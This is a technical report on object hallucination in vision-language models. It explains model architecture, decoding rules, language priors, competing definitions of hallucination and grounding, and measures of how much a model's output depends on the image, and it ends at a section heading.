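# Hallucination in Vision-Language Models: What Grounding Means and Why Models Name Objects That Are Not There

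## How a vision-language model describes an image

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and writes text in reply. People use these models, which include ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, to caption photographs, read charts and scanned documents, and answer questions about pictures. The models' descriptions are often right, but sometimes they mention things that the image does not show, which researchers call hallucination. Researchers call a description grounded if it keeps to what the image shows, although both terms have more than one meaning in the literature.

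Suppose a user asks a model to describe a photograph of a kitchen with an oven and a toaster but no fridge. The model writes "The image depicts a kitchen with an oven, a", and its next word is "fridge". *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* (Favero, Zancato and colleagues, 2024) opens with a similar case, in which a model gives a high probability to "fridge" even though the image has no fridge and a toaster is in plain view.

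### From pixels to vectors

Most vision-language models have an image encoder and a language model, joined by a small connector. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the usual encoder, which cuts the picture into small squares, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, and turns the pixel values of each square into a vector, a list of numbers. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 rows of 14 squares, or 196 vectors. These then pass through a transformer, a neural network whose "attention" layers add information from the other vectors to each one. The vector for a square on the toaster's edge then also contains some information about the rest of the counter.

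A language model cannot use these image vectors directly. It works with tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector called an embedding. The connector maps the image vectors into the same space as the embeddings. In the version of LLaVA (an open model from 2023) that Favero and colleagues tested, the connector is a single linear map. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-layer network that also merges each two-by-two block of image vectors into one, which would reduce 196 vectors to 49.

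Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, put the whole arrangement in one line:

p(a | x, q) = f(a | [Z ; emb(q)])

Here x is the image, q is the question, and a is the answer. Z is the sequence of image vectors after the connector, emb(q) is the sequence of question embeddings, and the semicolon joins the two into one sequence. The language model f processes this sequence as if every vector in it were a text token. Qwen3-VL also takes vectors from intermediate layers of the image encoder and adds them inside the first three layers of the language model.

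Another design, cross-attention, which DeepMind's Flamingo made popular in 2022, keeps the image vectors out of the row of text. Extra layers inside the language model let each text token draw on the image vectors directly, so the row stays short and the model needs much less memory. In *CASA*, Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025) compared the two designs on a simulated video stream, using a language model with two billion parameters. Cross-attention processed 6.8 frames a second, compared with 1.2 for insertion, and used about a fifth of the memory. Insertion has still become the dominant design. Cross-attention models have lagged on tasks such as reading charts and documents, although Böhle and colleagues found that the gap shrinks to a few percent on most benchmarks when both designs get the same training. Both designs produce the same form of output, which is the subject of most of what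 follows.

### One token at a time

That output is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, as a candidate for the next position in the text. The model adds one token, runs again on the longer text, adds another, and stops when it produces a special token that marks the end. Write c for the image, x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the description. The probability of the whole description is then a product:

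p(y | x, c) = p(y₁ | x, c) × p(y₂ | y₁, x, c) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x, c) × …

The probability of each token depends on the image, the prompt and all the tokens so far. The model therefore uses its own earlier words as input, just as it uses the user's. Once "fridge" is in the text, it stays there, and the model predicts every later token given a kitchen description that includes a fridge.

The language model computes a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Logits can be positive or negative. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so that the final values are all positive and add up to one.

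### Choosing the next token

The token the model writes depends on both the probabilities and a decoding rule, which whoever runs the model can change without retraining it. Suppose that after "The image depicts a kitchen with an oven, a" only four tokens had any chance of coming next. The numbers here are illustrative, and a real vocabulary has around a hundred thousand entries.

| Next token | Probability | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 2 |
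|---|---|---|---|
| fridge | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| toaster | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| sink | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| window | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so here it produces "fridge" on every run.

Sampling draws the token at random in proportion to its probability, so half of all runs would produce "fridge" and three in ten "toaster". A setting called temperature adjusts these probabilities. The program divides every logit by the temperature T before applying softmax, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At a temperature of 0.5, the four probabilities are squared to give 0.25, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.01. Dividing 0.25 by their sum, 0.36, gives the 0.69 in the table. Low temperatures bring sampling close to greedy decoding, and very high temperatures make all tokens nearly equally likely. No temperature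 changes the order, so "fridge" leads in every column. The standard temperature for LLaVA in the experiments of Favero and colleagues was 0.2, at which "fridge" would have a probability of about 0.93, so their "sampling" results are in practice for something very like greedy decoding.

Many systems also remove the least probable tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. With k = 2, "sink" and "window" are removed, and after rescaling "fridge" has a probability of 0.625 and "toaster" 0.375. Top-p sampling instead keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together exceed a threshold p.

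Greedy decoding does not always return the most probable description. Adding one more step to the illustration shows why, with each ending of the sentence treated as a single token to keep the sums short. After "fridge" the endings are "and a sink." with probability 0.4, "and a table." with 0.3 and "and a window." with 0.3. After "toaster" the ending "and a sink." has probability 0.9, and some other ending has 0.1. Greedy decoding picks "fridge", then "and a sink.", and together these have a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The same ending after "toaster" gives 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. No sentence that goes through the sink or the window can exceed 0.10, so the toaster sentence is the most probable, but greedy decoding ruled it out at the first step by picking "fridge". *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists this early loss of good sequences as the method's main disadvantage. Greedy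 decoding would have found the most probable sentence if "and a sink." had followed "toaster" with a probability of only 0.5.

Beam search can do better by keeping several partial texts at once. At each step it extends them all and keeps the most probable few, and at the end it returns the most probable text it has found. With a beam of two, it would keep both "fridge" and "toaster" after the first step and go on to find the toaster sentence, with its probability of 0.27. It can still miss the most probable text, because a text with an improbable start can be dropped before its probable continuation is reached. Long texts are also at a disadvantage because each added token multiplies the total probability by a number no greater than one, so implementations often correct the score for length.

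According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), developers have largely stopped using beam search for conversation and creative writing because the most probable text tends to be short, repetitive or bland. Beam search is still the closest practical approximation of the most probable whole description, so it is useful for testing whether that description would be free of invented objects.

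### The same prediction without the image

Without the photograph, the model can still compute probabilities for the next token from the prompt and the text so far. These probabilities are the language prior. In the notation above, the language prior is p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x), the usual factor without c. For the kitchen, it might give "fridge" 0.70, "sink" 0.15, "window" 0.10 and "toaster" 0.05 (these numbers are also illustrative). Adding the photograph makes "toaster" six times as probable, but "fridge" is still more likely.

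The prior changes with every word because the earlier tokens remain in the context. After "a kitchen with an oven", for example, it favours kitchen equipment more than it did before the description began. The prior is often right. Favero and colleagues give the example of "Peanut bu", which the model correctly completes as "butter" with or without the picture, and much the same holds for articles and prepositions. Text alone can also be enough to answer some questions about images. Lee and colleagues connected an image encoder to GLM-5.2, a language model with no vision of its own, and tested it on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images. It answered 56.8 percent correctly with the images and 42.3 percent without them, compared with an expected 12.2 percent for random guessing.

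Some authors use the term "language prior" differently. *First Logit Boosting* (Ha, Baek and So, 2026) defines language priors as the tendency of vision-language models to rely more on the text than on the visual input. A particular model might not have this tendency, but every vision-language model has a language prior in the sense of a set of probabilities, even if it never invents an object.

### Training, and the COCO photographs

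Developers normally join a language model already trained on a large amount of text to an image encoder that was trained separately beforehand, then tune the combination on images paired with text. At each position in the text, the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually comes next more probable. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the next token is "toaster" and the model gave it a probability of 0.30, the penalty is about 1.2; at 0.60 it would be about 0.5.

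Developers differ in which parts of the model they tune. The Qwen Team first trained only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens, and then all three parts together on roughly two trillion more, with later stages for following instructions and for reasoning. LLaVA's developers left the image encoder unchanged. Lee and colleagues froze everything except a connector of 50 million parameters, attached to a language model of 743 billion, but they note that most current models come from training the encoder and the language model together. Some recent families combine images and text even earlier in training. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes Qwen3.5 as natively trained on interleaved text, images and video.

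Much of the evidence on invented objects comes from one collection of photographs, Microsoft's Common Objects in Context (COCO). In *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) gathered 328,000 pictures, mostly everyday scenes from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They searched for pairs of things, such as a dog and a car, because a search for "dog" alone tends to return portraits of dogs rather than cluttered scenes. The average picture has 7.7 labelled objects. Eight paid workers checked each image for each group of categories. A category went forward if at least one worker marked it, and later stages removed the mistakes. Workers then traced the outline of each object.

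COCO's object categories are few and deliberately plain. Lin and colleagues drew up 272 candidates, partly by asking children aged four to eight to name everything they could see, then voted the list down to 91. The 2014 release has labels for 80 of them, which is still the standard number. Lin and colleagues dropped the other eleven, including mirror, window and door, which they found ambiguous and hard to label, and blender, which was too rare. The categories cover things with clear boundaries, such as people, dogs, chairs and cars, and leave out sky, street and grass. If the model had written "window" in the kitchen description, we could not have used COCO's object labels to check it.

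Each picture in COCO also has five captions by different people. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) report in *Microsoft COCO Captions* that these people were told to describe all the important parts of the scene, leave out unimportant details, and write at least eight words. All five captions can therefore omit a toaster that is on the counter. Chen and colleagues thought the reverse error, naming something absent, was so unlikely that their simple model of how people choose words gave it a probability of zero.

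## What counts as a hallucination

Nearly every researcher would call the fridge in the kitchen description a hallucination. They agree much less about mentioning a toaster just outside the frame, or making a true remark about the history of a building in the picture. A model's hallucination rate therefore depends partly on the definition used to count hallucinations.

### Absent objects and unsupported text

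*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives the narrowest definition in wide use. It studies captioning models that name objects "not actually in a scene". In its opening example, a model describes a woman talking on a cell phone as sitting on a bench, but there is no bench in the photograph. The definition covers only whole objects, so describing a silver toaster as red would not count as a hallucination.

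Omissions also don't count as hallucinations. Rohrbach and colleagues point out that a caption is a summary, and that people do not generally expect it to list everything in the picture. They cite a captioning contest in which human judges valued correctness more than specificity. Visually impaired users of automatic captions had more mixed preferences, and some cared more about coverage.

A wider definition comes from research on summarising news. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) counted a summary as hallucinated if it had any span of words "not supported by the input document". Most work on vision-language models now uses roughly the same definition, with "image" in place of "document".

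Maynez and colleagues also divided hallucinations by where the material comes from. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents something in the source, while an extrinsic one adds something the source does not contain. One article in their study is about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. One system's summary of it referred to "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". Khan and the office both appear in the article, but nothing in it confirms that he had been mayor, so the error is intrinsic. Another system called the candidate Nigel, a name that does not appear in the article, so that error is extrinsic.

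Many later papers use the same two words differently, as Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. In those papers, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one cannot be verified from it. The phrase about Khan would then be extrinsic, because the article neither confirms nor contradicts it. With photographs, the label also depends on the framing. "A fridge" is intrinsic if the picture shows the whole kitchen with no fridge in view, but extrinsic if it shows only one corner.

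### Faithful to the source, or true of the world

An unsupported statement can still be true. Maynez and colleagues had annotators check summaries that four systems and the BBC's journalists wrote for 500 BBC articles. One system correctly dated the London election to 2016, although the article never mentions the year. By the study's definition, 76.9 percent of the journalists' summaries contained a hallucination, compared with 73 to 79 percent of the systems'. The journalists had written their summaries to introduce the articles, so they often included facts that the rest of the text did not repeat. Maynez and colleagues presumed that those facts were true. In the systems' summaries, over 90 percent of the extrinsic hallucinations were false.

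A statement is faithful if it agrees with the source and factual if it agrees with the world. If a model captions a photo of an ordinary tropical beach "a beach in Thailand", the caption may well be factual, but it is unfaithful because the photo does not show which country the beach is in. Conversely, "a marble counter" may be faithful to a photo of a film set but false, because the counter is painted plywood. Maynez and colleagues accepted unfaithful summaries if the added facts were correct and improved the summary, but noted that the field had no consensus on this.

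Liu and colleagues try to fit all these definitions into one scheme. Under it, an evaluator must first choose a reference world (what counts as true), a view (which part of that world the model can access) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when two disagree). Suppose a user gives a model a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. This reply is a hallucination if the reference world is the passage, but not if it is the real world.

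With those choices made, the output y breaks down into a set of separate claims, C(y). A truth function T gives each claim c one of three values for the input x: true, false or unknown. The output contains a hallucination if and only if

T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y).

Liu and colleagues' scheme does not count unknown claims as hallucinations, which conflicts with current practice for images. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, define hallucination as content that is "unsupported by or contradictory to" the image, and they told their annotators to treat unverifiable factual claims as hallucinations. By their definition, the claim that the beach is in Thailand is a hallucination, whereas Liu and colleagues' scheme classes it as unknown when the image is the reference world.

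There is a good argument for applying the stricter rule to image descriptions. If unknown claims don't count as hallucinations, a model could describe plausible furniture in the unseen half of every room without ever hallucinating. Liu and colleagues could avoid this by adding a rule that the image is a complete account of the scene, as they do for the source article in their summary example. But then a true statement about the other half of the room would count as false.

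### Types of error

Early schemes for classifying hallucinations about images had three types: wrong objects, wrong attributes (such as colour) and wrong relations (such as what is on top of what). Later schemes added invented events, wrong counts and misread text, and one had eight types. Mickus and colleagues kept their list short so that annotators could apply it reliably. SHROOM-Visions, a 2026 contest to build systems that find hallucinations in the output of vision-language models, used their list. The labels are listed below, with kitchen examples added for illustration.

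| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Something that is not in the image | "A fridge", where there is none |
| Mischaracterization | Something visible, wrongly described | "A red toaster", where it is silver |
| OCR problem | A misreading of visible text | "MALT", on a jar that says "SALT" |
| Miscounting | The wrong number of visible things | "Two toasters", where there is one |
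| Other | Any other hallucination | |

Errors about attributes and relations both count as mischaracterization. *SKstars at SHROOM* (Athar, Ahsan and Jung, 2026) reports that this label accounted for 44.1 percent of the marked passages in the English training data, and invention for 40.4 percent. Annotators often disagreed about which of the two applied. The rule is that giving an object in the image the wrong name, such as calling a tall white cupboard a fridge, is a mischaracterization, while mentioning a fridge when the image contains nothing like one is an invention. Someone who sees only the word "fridge" in the text has to guess which object, if any, the model mistook for one.

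The SHROOM-Visions labels have no separate category for faulty reasoning, such as reading two prices correctly from a receipt but adding them up wrongly. *HalluScope* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme from an earlier benchmark, MHALO, that separates perception errors from reasoning errors. A perception error is a failure to recognise something or to extract information from the image. A reasoning error is a wrong inference from what the model has perceived. Jin and colleagues use 12 types in all and give spatial reasoning as an example of the reasoning group, whereas Mickus and colleagues count describing a cup in the wrong place as mischaracterization, along with describing a shirt in the wrong colour.

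Jin and colleagues argue that different types of hallucination need different remedies, because looking at the image again may fix a misrecognised object but a bad inference needs other checks. They trained two models on labels from Google's Gemini 3 Pro to locate, classify and explain hallucinations. Their best classification score was 59.6 out of 100 when every hallucination counted equally and 51.7 when every type counted equally, which suggests that some of the rarer types are hard to tell apart. When they gave the full diagnosis to Qwen3-VL-8B, its accuracy rose from 68.8 to 81.2 percent. The diagnosis includes a suggested correction, so the type labels alone may account for little of the improvement.

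### A probability for every character

Systems entered in SHROOM-Visions had to estimate, for every character in a response, the probability that it belonged to a hallucination (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*, 2026). This lets the organisers keep the annotators' disagreements in the data instead of forcing a single answer.

Mickus and colleagues built the dataset, called SHEEP, from 18,400 responses by five models (Gemma 3, InternVL3, MiniCPM-V 4.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL) and 1,600 responses with deliberate errors. The texts are in Chinese, English, French and Italian. People wrote 400 of the 1,600, and the other 1,200 are machine translations of those, which the researchers checked and corrected by hand. Three annotators marked the hallucinated passages in each response, with instructions to mark as few characters as a correction would require. A character's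 "true" probability is the share of annotators who marked it (0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1).

In one French example, the model is asked what the black sheep is doing. It answers that the sheep is grazing, then adds details about its lowered head and the green lawn. One annotator marked four short passages as invented, another marked two long ones, and the third marked the whole response. "Mouton noir" (black sheep) therefore gets a probability of 1, "est en train de" (is in the process of) gets 2/3, and the opening "Le" gets 1/3. A yes-or-no label for "est en train de" would have hidden the annotators' disagreement.

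Annotators also disagreed about whether a response contained any hallucination at all. Mickus and colleagues measured this with a version of Krippendorff's alpha, which for a yes-or-no judgement works out as

α = 1 − 2d,

where d is the share of annotator pairs who disagree. An alpha of 0 is what coin tosses would give and 1 is perfect agreement. For randomly chosen model responses alpha was 0.41, so pairs of annotators agreed about 70 percent of the time. For the human-written responses it was 0.57, or about 79 percent. The writers had put in mistakes that a reader could discover from the image, and a fifth of the pairs still disagreed.

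Annotators agreed even less about which characters to mark. Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026), in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, found that 80 to 86 percent of the characters marked as hallucinated, depending on the language, were marked by only one of the three annotators. Some of these marks may be mistakes, and others may be real errors that the other two annotators missed. Ehsan and colleagues also found that annotators applied the definition differently. Some marked place names that were correct but had to be inferred from the scene, and some marked a true elaboration because it was attached to a false attribute.

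This also affects any rate taken from the data. Athar and colleagues report that 74.7 percent of the English training responses contain at least one marked passage, but a response counts even if only one annotator marked it. The pictures and questions were also meant to be difficult. One source has questions with false premises, and the other has oddities such as three-legged cats. The figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often these models hallucinate about ordinary photographs.

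Twenty-seven teams entered the contest. Vázquez and colleagues scored the teams' systems in three ways and averaged the results over the four languages. The best correlation between the predicted and the annotators' probabilities was 0.58, where 1 would mean that a system ranked the characters just as the annotators did. The best score was 0.46 when systems also had to identify the type of hallucination correctly. The best score was 0.51 on the third measure, which divides the number of characters that both the system and the annotators marked by the number that either marked. Pairs of human annotators did no better on a similar measure of overlap, scoring from 0.35 in English to 0.43 in Chinese and Italian. These figures are not strictly comparable with the systems' scores, because each system was compared with the combined marks of all the annotators.

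Ehsan and colleagues came first in three of the languages by having five models vote on each character. On average, 0.11 human annotators had marked a character that none of the models flagged, and 2.07 had marked a character that all five flagged. The models' disagreements therefore partly match the humans', which suggests that some passages really are more debatable than others.

### Whether a hallucination has to be confident

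Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to reserve the word for confident errors. They audited 91 papers on text-only models from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, all with "hallucination" in the title. Only 35 percent defined hallucination as confident incorrectness. Elsewhere they describe the same group as defining it as a confident "or plausible" error, so the share that requires confidence may be smaller. They also surveyed 24 first authors. All but one said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, and four said they had done so in their own work.

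Some definitions that cover images also mention the model's confidence. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes hallucination as a model stating incorrect "facts" with high confidence.

The case for this is that an error stated without hedging gives the reader no reason to check, whereas "I'm not sure, but there may be a fridge" does. That matters most for people who cannot see the picture. Kim and colleagues call a response confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty, so the term describes the wording, not the model's probabilities. The wording may not reflect those probabilities. In the kitchen illustration, greedy decoding wrote "a fridge" when that token had a probability of 0.50, and it would have written the same words at 0.95.

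For image descriptions, though, it seems better to label confidence separately than to include it in the definition. Most captions are flat statements, so requiring confidence would not change how they are classified. A hedged caption can also be unfaithful to the image. For example, a clear photograph of a whole kitchen without a fridge does not support "there is probably a fridge". Liu and colleagues make a related point about a software agent that overlooks the "Submit" button on a web page. If the agent says it is unsure how to go on, it avoids a false statement, but its representation of the page is still wrong.

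Kim and colleagues propose a test that involves asking the model each question in several wordings. If no answer is correct and at least one expresses uncertainty, they class the error as uncertainty rather than hallucination. With images, a model could flatly tell a user that there is a fridge when there isn't, and the error would not count as a hallucination if the model had hedged on another wording that the user never typed.

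Mickus and colleagues are not quite consistent about hedges. In the body of their paper, they call phrases such as "it looks like" desirable and say annotators should not mark them. Their guidelines for annotators exempt the hedging phrase but not the claim inside it. If the image shows no fridge, an annotator would mark "fridge" in "there is probably a fridge" but leave "probably" unmarked. This rule is more useful because it keeps the unsupported object in the count and leaves the hedge in the text for anyone who wants to study it.

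### Hard cases

The table applies five definitions to eight cases. Few of the cases appear in the papers, so most entries are interpretations of each definition's wording. "False" is Liu and colleagues' definition, applied with the image as the reference world, and "confidently wrong" is Kim and colleagues' definition.

| Case | Object not in the scene | Unsupported by the input | SHROOM-Visions | False | Confidently wrong |
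|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A fridge", with only its handle in view | No | No, if the handle is enough | No, if the handle is enough | No | No |
| "A toaster", in the room but outside the frame | Depends on "scene" | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on the answer key |
| "There is probably a fridge", with none there | Yes | Unclear | Yes, by the guidelines | Outside its scope | No |
| "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889" | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
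| "A dog", for a cat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "A fridge", for one on a poster | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| "There is no toaster", with one in view | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No mention of a visible toaster | No | No | No | No | No |

A visible part can be enough evidence for a statement about the whole. Maynez and colleagues do not count anything that a reader can infer from the source as a hallucination, and Mickus and colleagues allow "a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. But a long steel handle at the edge of the frame might belong to a fridge or a tall cupboard, and the guidelines for SHROOM-Visions also count answers that are "more specific than [they] should be" as hallucinations. Under those guidelines, "a large appliance or cupboard" would be safe, but "a fridge" would be a guess, even if it happened to be right.

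Naming the toaster outside the frame is the same kind of guess, but with no visible evidence. Rohrbach and colleagues describe hallucinated objects both as not in the "scene" and as not in the "image", and only the second wording clearly covers the toaster. Their experiments relied on labels and captions for the photograph, so they would have counted the toaster as hallucinated even if it stood elsewhere in the room.

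A photograph of a landmark can support only part of a statement about it. A photograph of the Eiffel Tower may be enough to identify the tower, and so to place the street in Paris, but it does not show the year the tower opened. Under the SHROOM-Visions guidelines, even the correct opening year is therefore a hallucination. This rule is reasonable if the user asked for a description, but it would make every correct answer a hallucination if the user asked when the tower opened.

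All five definitions cover a model that calls a cat a dog without hedging. Some researchers would still separate this error from an invented fridge by its cause. According to Liu and colleagues, the benchmark HallusionBench distinguishes "language hallucination", in which the model's expectations override what is in the image, from "visual illusion", in which the model misperceives the image. The distinction matters for anyone trying to fix a model, but it does not work well as a definition because either cause can produce the same wrong word.

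None of the definitions has a rule for posters, photographs within photographs or reflections. If the only fridge in a picture of a kitchen is on a poster, "a poster of a fridge" is correct and "the kitchen has a fridge" is wrong. "A fridge" on its own could mean either, so the verdict depends on how the annotator reads it.

Checking only for the names of absent objects misjudges denials. If a picture shows a toaster but no fridge, "There is no toaster" is false although it names only an object in the picture, and "There is no fridge" is true although it names an absent one. Omitting an object says nothing false, and both Rohrbach and colleagues and Mickus and colleagues exclude omissions from hallucination. An omission becomes a different kind of error when the model also claims that its list is complete, as in "the counter holds only a kettle" when there is a toaster on the counter.

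### A working definition

In this report, a hallucination is stated content that the input image does not support, either because the image contradicts it or because the image does not contain enough evidence for it. An object hallucination is the narrower case in which the text describes an object as being in the image when it is not. Neither definition depends on the model's confidence or the cause of the error, and neither includes omissions. If the user supplied no image, a confident description of one (a "mirage") is also a hallucination, because there is no image to support it.

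People applying the definition still have to decide how much of a fridge must be visible for a model to name it, and whether a fridge on a poster counts. For hedged claims, a sensible default is the annotators' rule of judging the claim inside the hedge. Outside knowledge is the most awkward case, because the definition taken literally counts the Eiffel Tower's opening date as a hallucination even when the user asked for it. It makes more sense to check the identification of the tower against the image and the date against the historical record.

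## What it means for a statement to be grounded in an image

Many researchers call a statement grounded if the image supports it, which fits the definition of a hallucination as content that the image does not support. Others call a statement grounded if the model used the image to produce it, or if the model can mark the part of the image that the statement describes. A statement can meet any one of these definitions without meeting the others, so evidence about one may not apply to another.

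The sentence "There is a toaster on the counter" has image support if the picture shows a toaster on the counter. Checking this takes only the sentence and the picture, regardless of how the sentence was produced. The sentence has image dependence if the model would have written something else for a different picture. This is a fact about the model, and testing it takes at least two runs. Localisation means linking the phrase "a toaster" to a region of the picture, usually by giving the coordinates of a rectangle around the toaster, called a bounding box.

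In computer vision, grounding usually means localisation. According to the survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025), earlier work used "visual grounding" to mean finding the one region that matches a phrase. The survey extends the term to questions and instructions, such as asking which of several objects can cut things.

*Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026) separates support from localisation. Its system first classifies whether the image entails a claim, contradicts it or leaves it undecided, and only then searches for a region. If the claim is "the toaster is red" and the toaster is silver, the system draws a box around the toaster, because that is the evidence against the claim. An undecided claim gets no box, since nothing in the image settles it. Some supported claims are also hard to localise, such as "there is no fridge", for which the evidence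 is the whole photograph.

"Grounding" also has two older senses. In cognitive science, it is how two speakers build up the shared information they need to understand each other, for example by asking "which coat do you mean?" Research in language processing tends to call any link between text and data "grounding", and Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021) argue in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* that the field should also study this back-and-forth between speakers. In philosophy, grounding is what gives a system's internal symbols their meaning. A person who knows no Chinese could not learn it from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, because it explains unfamiliar symbols only with other unfamiliar symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that training on images is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding in this sense. Even a model whose word "fridge" refers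 to fridges can use it to describe a kitchen that has none.

Research on hallucination needs the support sense of grounding, because hallucination is defined in terms of support. Dependence helps explain why a statement has or lacks support, and helps predict whether the model would describe the next image correctly.

### Support without dependence, and the reverse

Suppose the user's prompt is "Describe this kitchen". The prompt gives the model the word "kitchen" regardless of what the image shows. The table lists four things the model might write. Here, a phrase depends on the image if the model would no longer write it after someone edited out the thing it describes, or the thing the model mistook for it.

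| | Depends on the image | Does not depend on the image |
|---|---|---|
| **Image supports it** | "A toaster", seen and named | "An oven", guessed from the word "kitchen", and there is one |
| **Image does not support it** | "A fridge", misread from a tall white cupboard | "A fridge", supplied by habit, with nothing like one in view |

A test that counts absent objects would treat the two fridges alike, although they need different remedies. Giving the image more weight might remove the fridge that came from habit, but it could make the model more likely to call the cupboard a fridge. The test also would not detect the problem with the oven, which shows up only on a picture of a kitchen without one, where the model would write "an oven" again.

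How much a statement depends on a picture also varies with how the picture is changed. A model might stop mentioning an oven if a beach replaced the whole kitchen, but keep mentioning it if only the oven were erased. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports a test of the second kind. The researchers replaced one object in a picture with a different one and asked models whether the original object was there. The right answer was always no, but LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes 63 percent of the time, Gemma-3-12B 50 percent, Qwen3-VL-32B 35 percent, and the small Qwen3-VL-4B 27 percent, the lowest rate. The edits had some effect on the models' answers, but the rest of the scene was often enough to produce a yes. Such an answer depends on the image, but not on the part the question is about.

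### Two measures of dependence

Favero and colleagues measure dependence one token at a time. Their prompt dependency measure (PDM) is the distance between the model's probabilities for the next token with the image and without it:

PDM = dist( p(· | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x, c), p(· | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) )

As before, c is the image, x is the prompt and the y's are the tokens so far. The dot stands for every token in the vocabulary, so the measure compares two whole sets of probabilities. Several distances would do. Favero and colleagues mainly use the Hellinger distance, which for two sets of probabilities p and q is

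H(p, q) = (1/√2) × √( Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² ).

It is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they have no possible token in common.

Suppose the next token can only be "fridge" or "cupboard". Their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 with the image, and 0.2 and 0.8 without it. The square roots of 0.8 and 0.2 are 0.894 and 0.447, so the roots differ by 0.447 for each token. Squaring that difference gives 0.2 for each token, and the two squares add up to 0.4. The square root of 0.4 is 0.632, and dividing that by √2 gives a PDM of 0.447.

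This calculation does not use what the picture actually shows. If the picture shows a fridge, the image has corrected a wrong guess. If it shows a tall cupboard, the image has led the model to replace a right guess with a wrong one. The PDM is 0.447 in both cases, so a high value is not evidence that the model's answer is true.

The kitchen from the first section is a more mixed case. With the photograph, "fridge", "toaster", "sink" and "window" had probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10. Without it, they had 0.70, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.10. The PDM is 0.25, and the only word the photograph makes more likely is "toaster", which names an object that is there. Greedy decoding still writes the invented "fridge". Because PDM describes a position in the text rather than the word written there, an invented object can appear at a position where the image had a clear influence.

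A low PDM does not show hallucination either, because the language prior is often right. Favero and colleagues also point out that the text may already contain what the model took from the image. Once a description has mentioned enough of a kitchen's contents, the word "kitchen" is likely with or without the image. The image may still have influenced that word through the earlier words, but PDM does not measure this influence, because the runs with and without the image receive the same earlier words.

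PDM is useful because it needs no labels or human judgement, so researchers can compute it for any text that a model writes. They can then check separately whether low values coincide with invented objects. Favero and colleagues found that PDM falls as a description gets longer.

The second measure swaps the image instead of removing it. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, define a model's "grounding" as

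G = E[ KL( p(· | Q, V) ‖ p(· | Q, V′) ) ].

Q is a question, V is its image, and V′ is another image drawn at random from those that go with the same question. E is the average over questions and pairs of images. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of pᵢ × ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) over all possible answers. It is 0 when the two sets of probabilities, p and q, are the same, and unlike the Hellinger distance, it has no upper limit.

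Suppose the question is "Is the tall white thing a fridge or a cupboard?" For half the pictures, the model gives "fridge" 0.8 and "cupboard" 0.2, and for the other half it gives the reverse. When V and V′ come from different halves, the divergence is 0.8 × ln 4 + 0.2 × ln ¼, or about 0.83. When they come from the same half, it is 0. Each case happens half the time, so G is about 0.42.

G is zero if and only if the answer probabilities never change with the image, and Ahmed and colleagues use this to analyse models that answer questions about images they never received. Despite its name, G measures how much the answers depend on the image, not whether the image supports them. A model that called every fridge a cupboard and every cupboard a fridge would have the same G as a model that got them all right.

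Many experiments use a simpler measure, the accuracy that a model gains from having the image. *Perceptual Score* (2021) defines a normalised version of this gain for any type of input, and the score can be negative if the input confuses the model. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), the gain ranged from 16 to 45 percentage points, and Qwen3.5-9B gained the most. Unlike PDM and G, accuracy depends on whether the answer is correct. But it misses changes that don't alter the top answer, like the fall of "fridge" from 0.70 to 0.50. *Seeing without Looking* notes that a prediction can stay the same even when the model's internal support for it is much weaker.

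### Removing the image or swapping it

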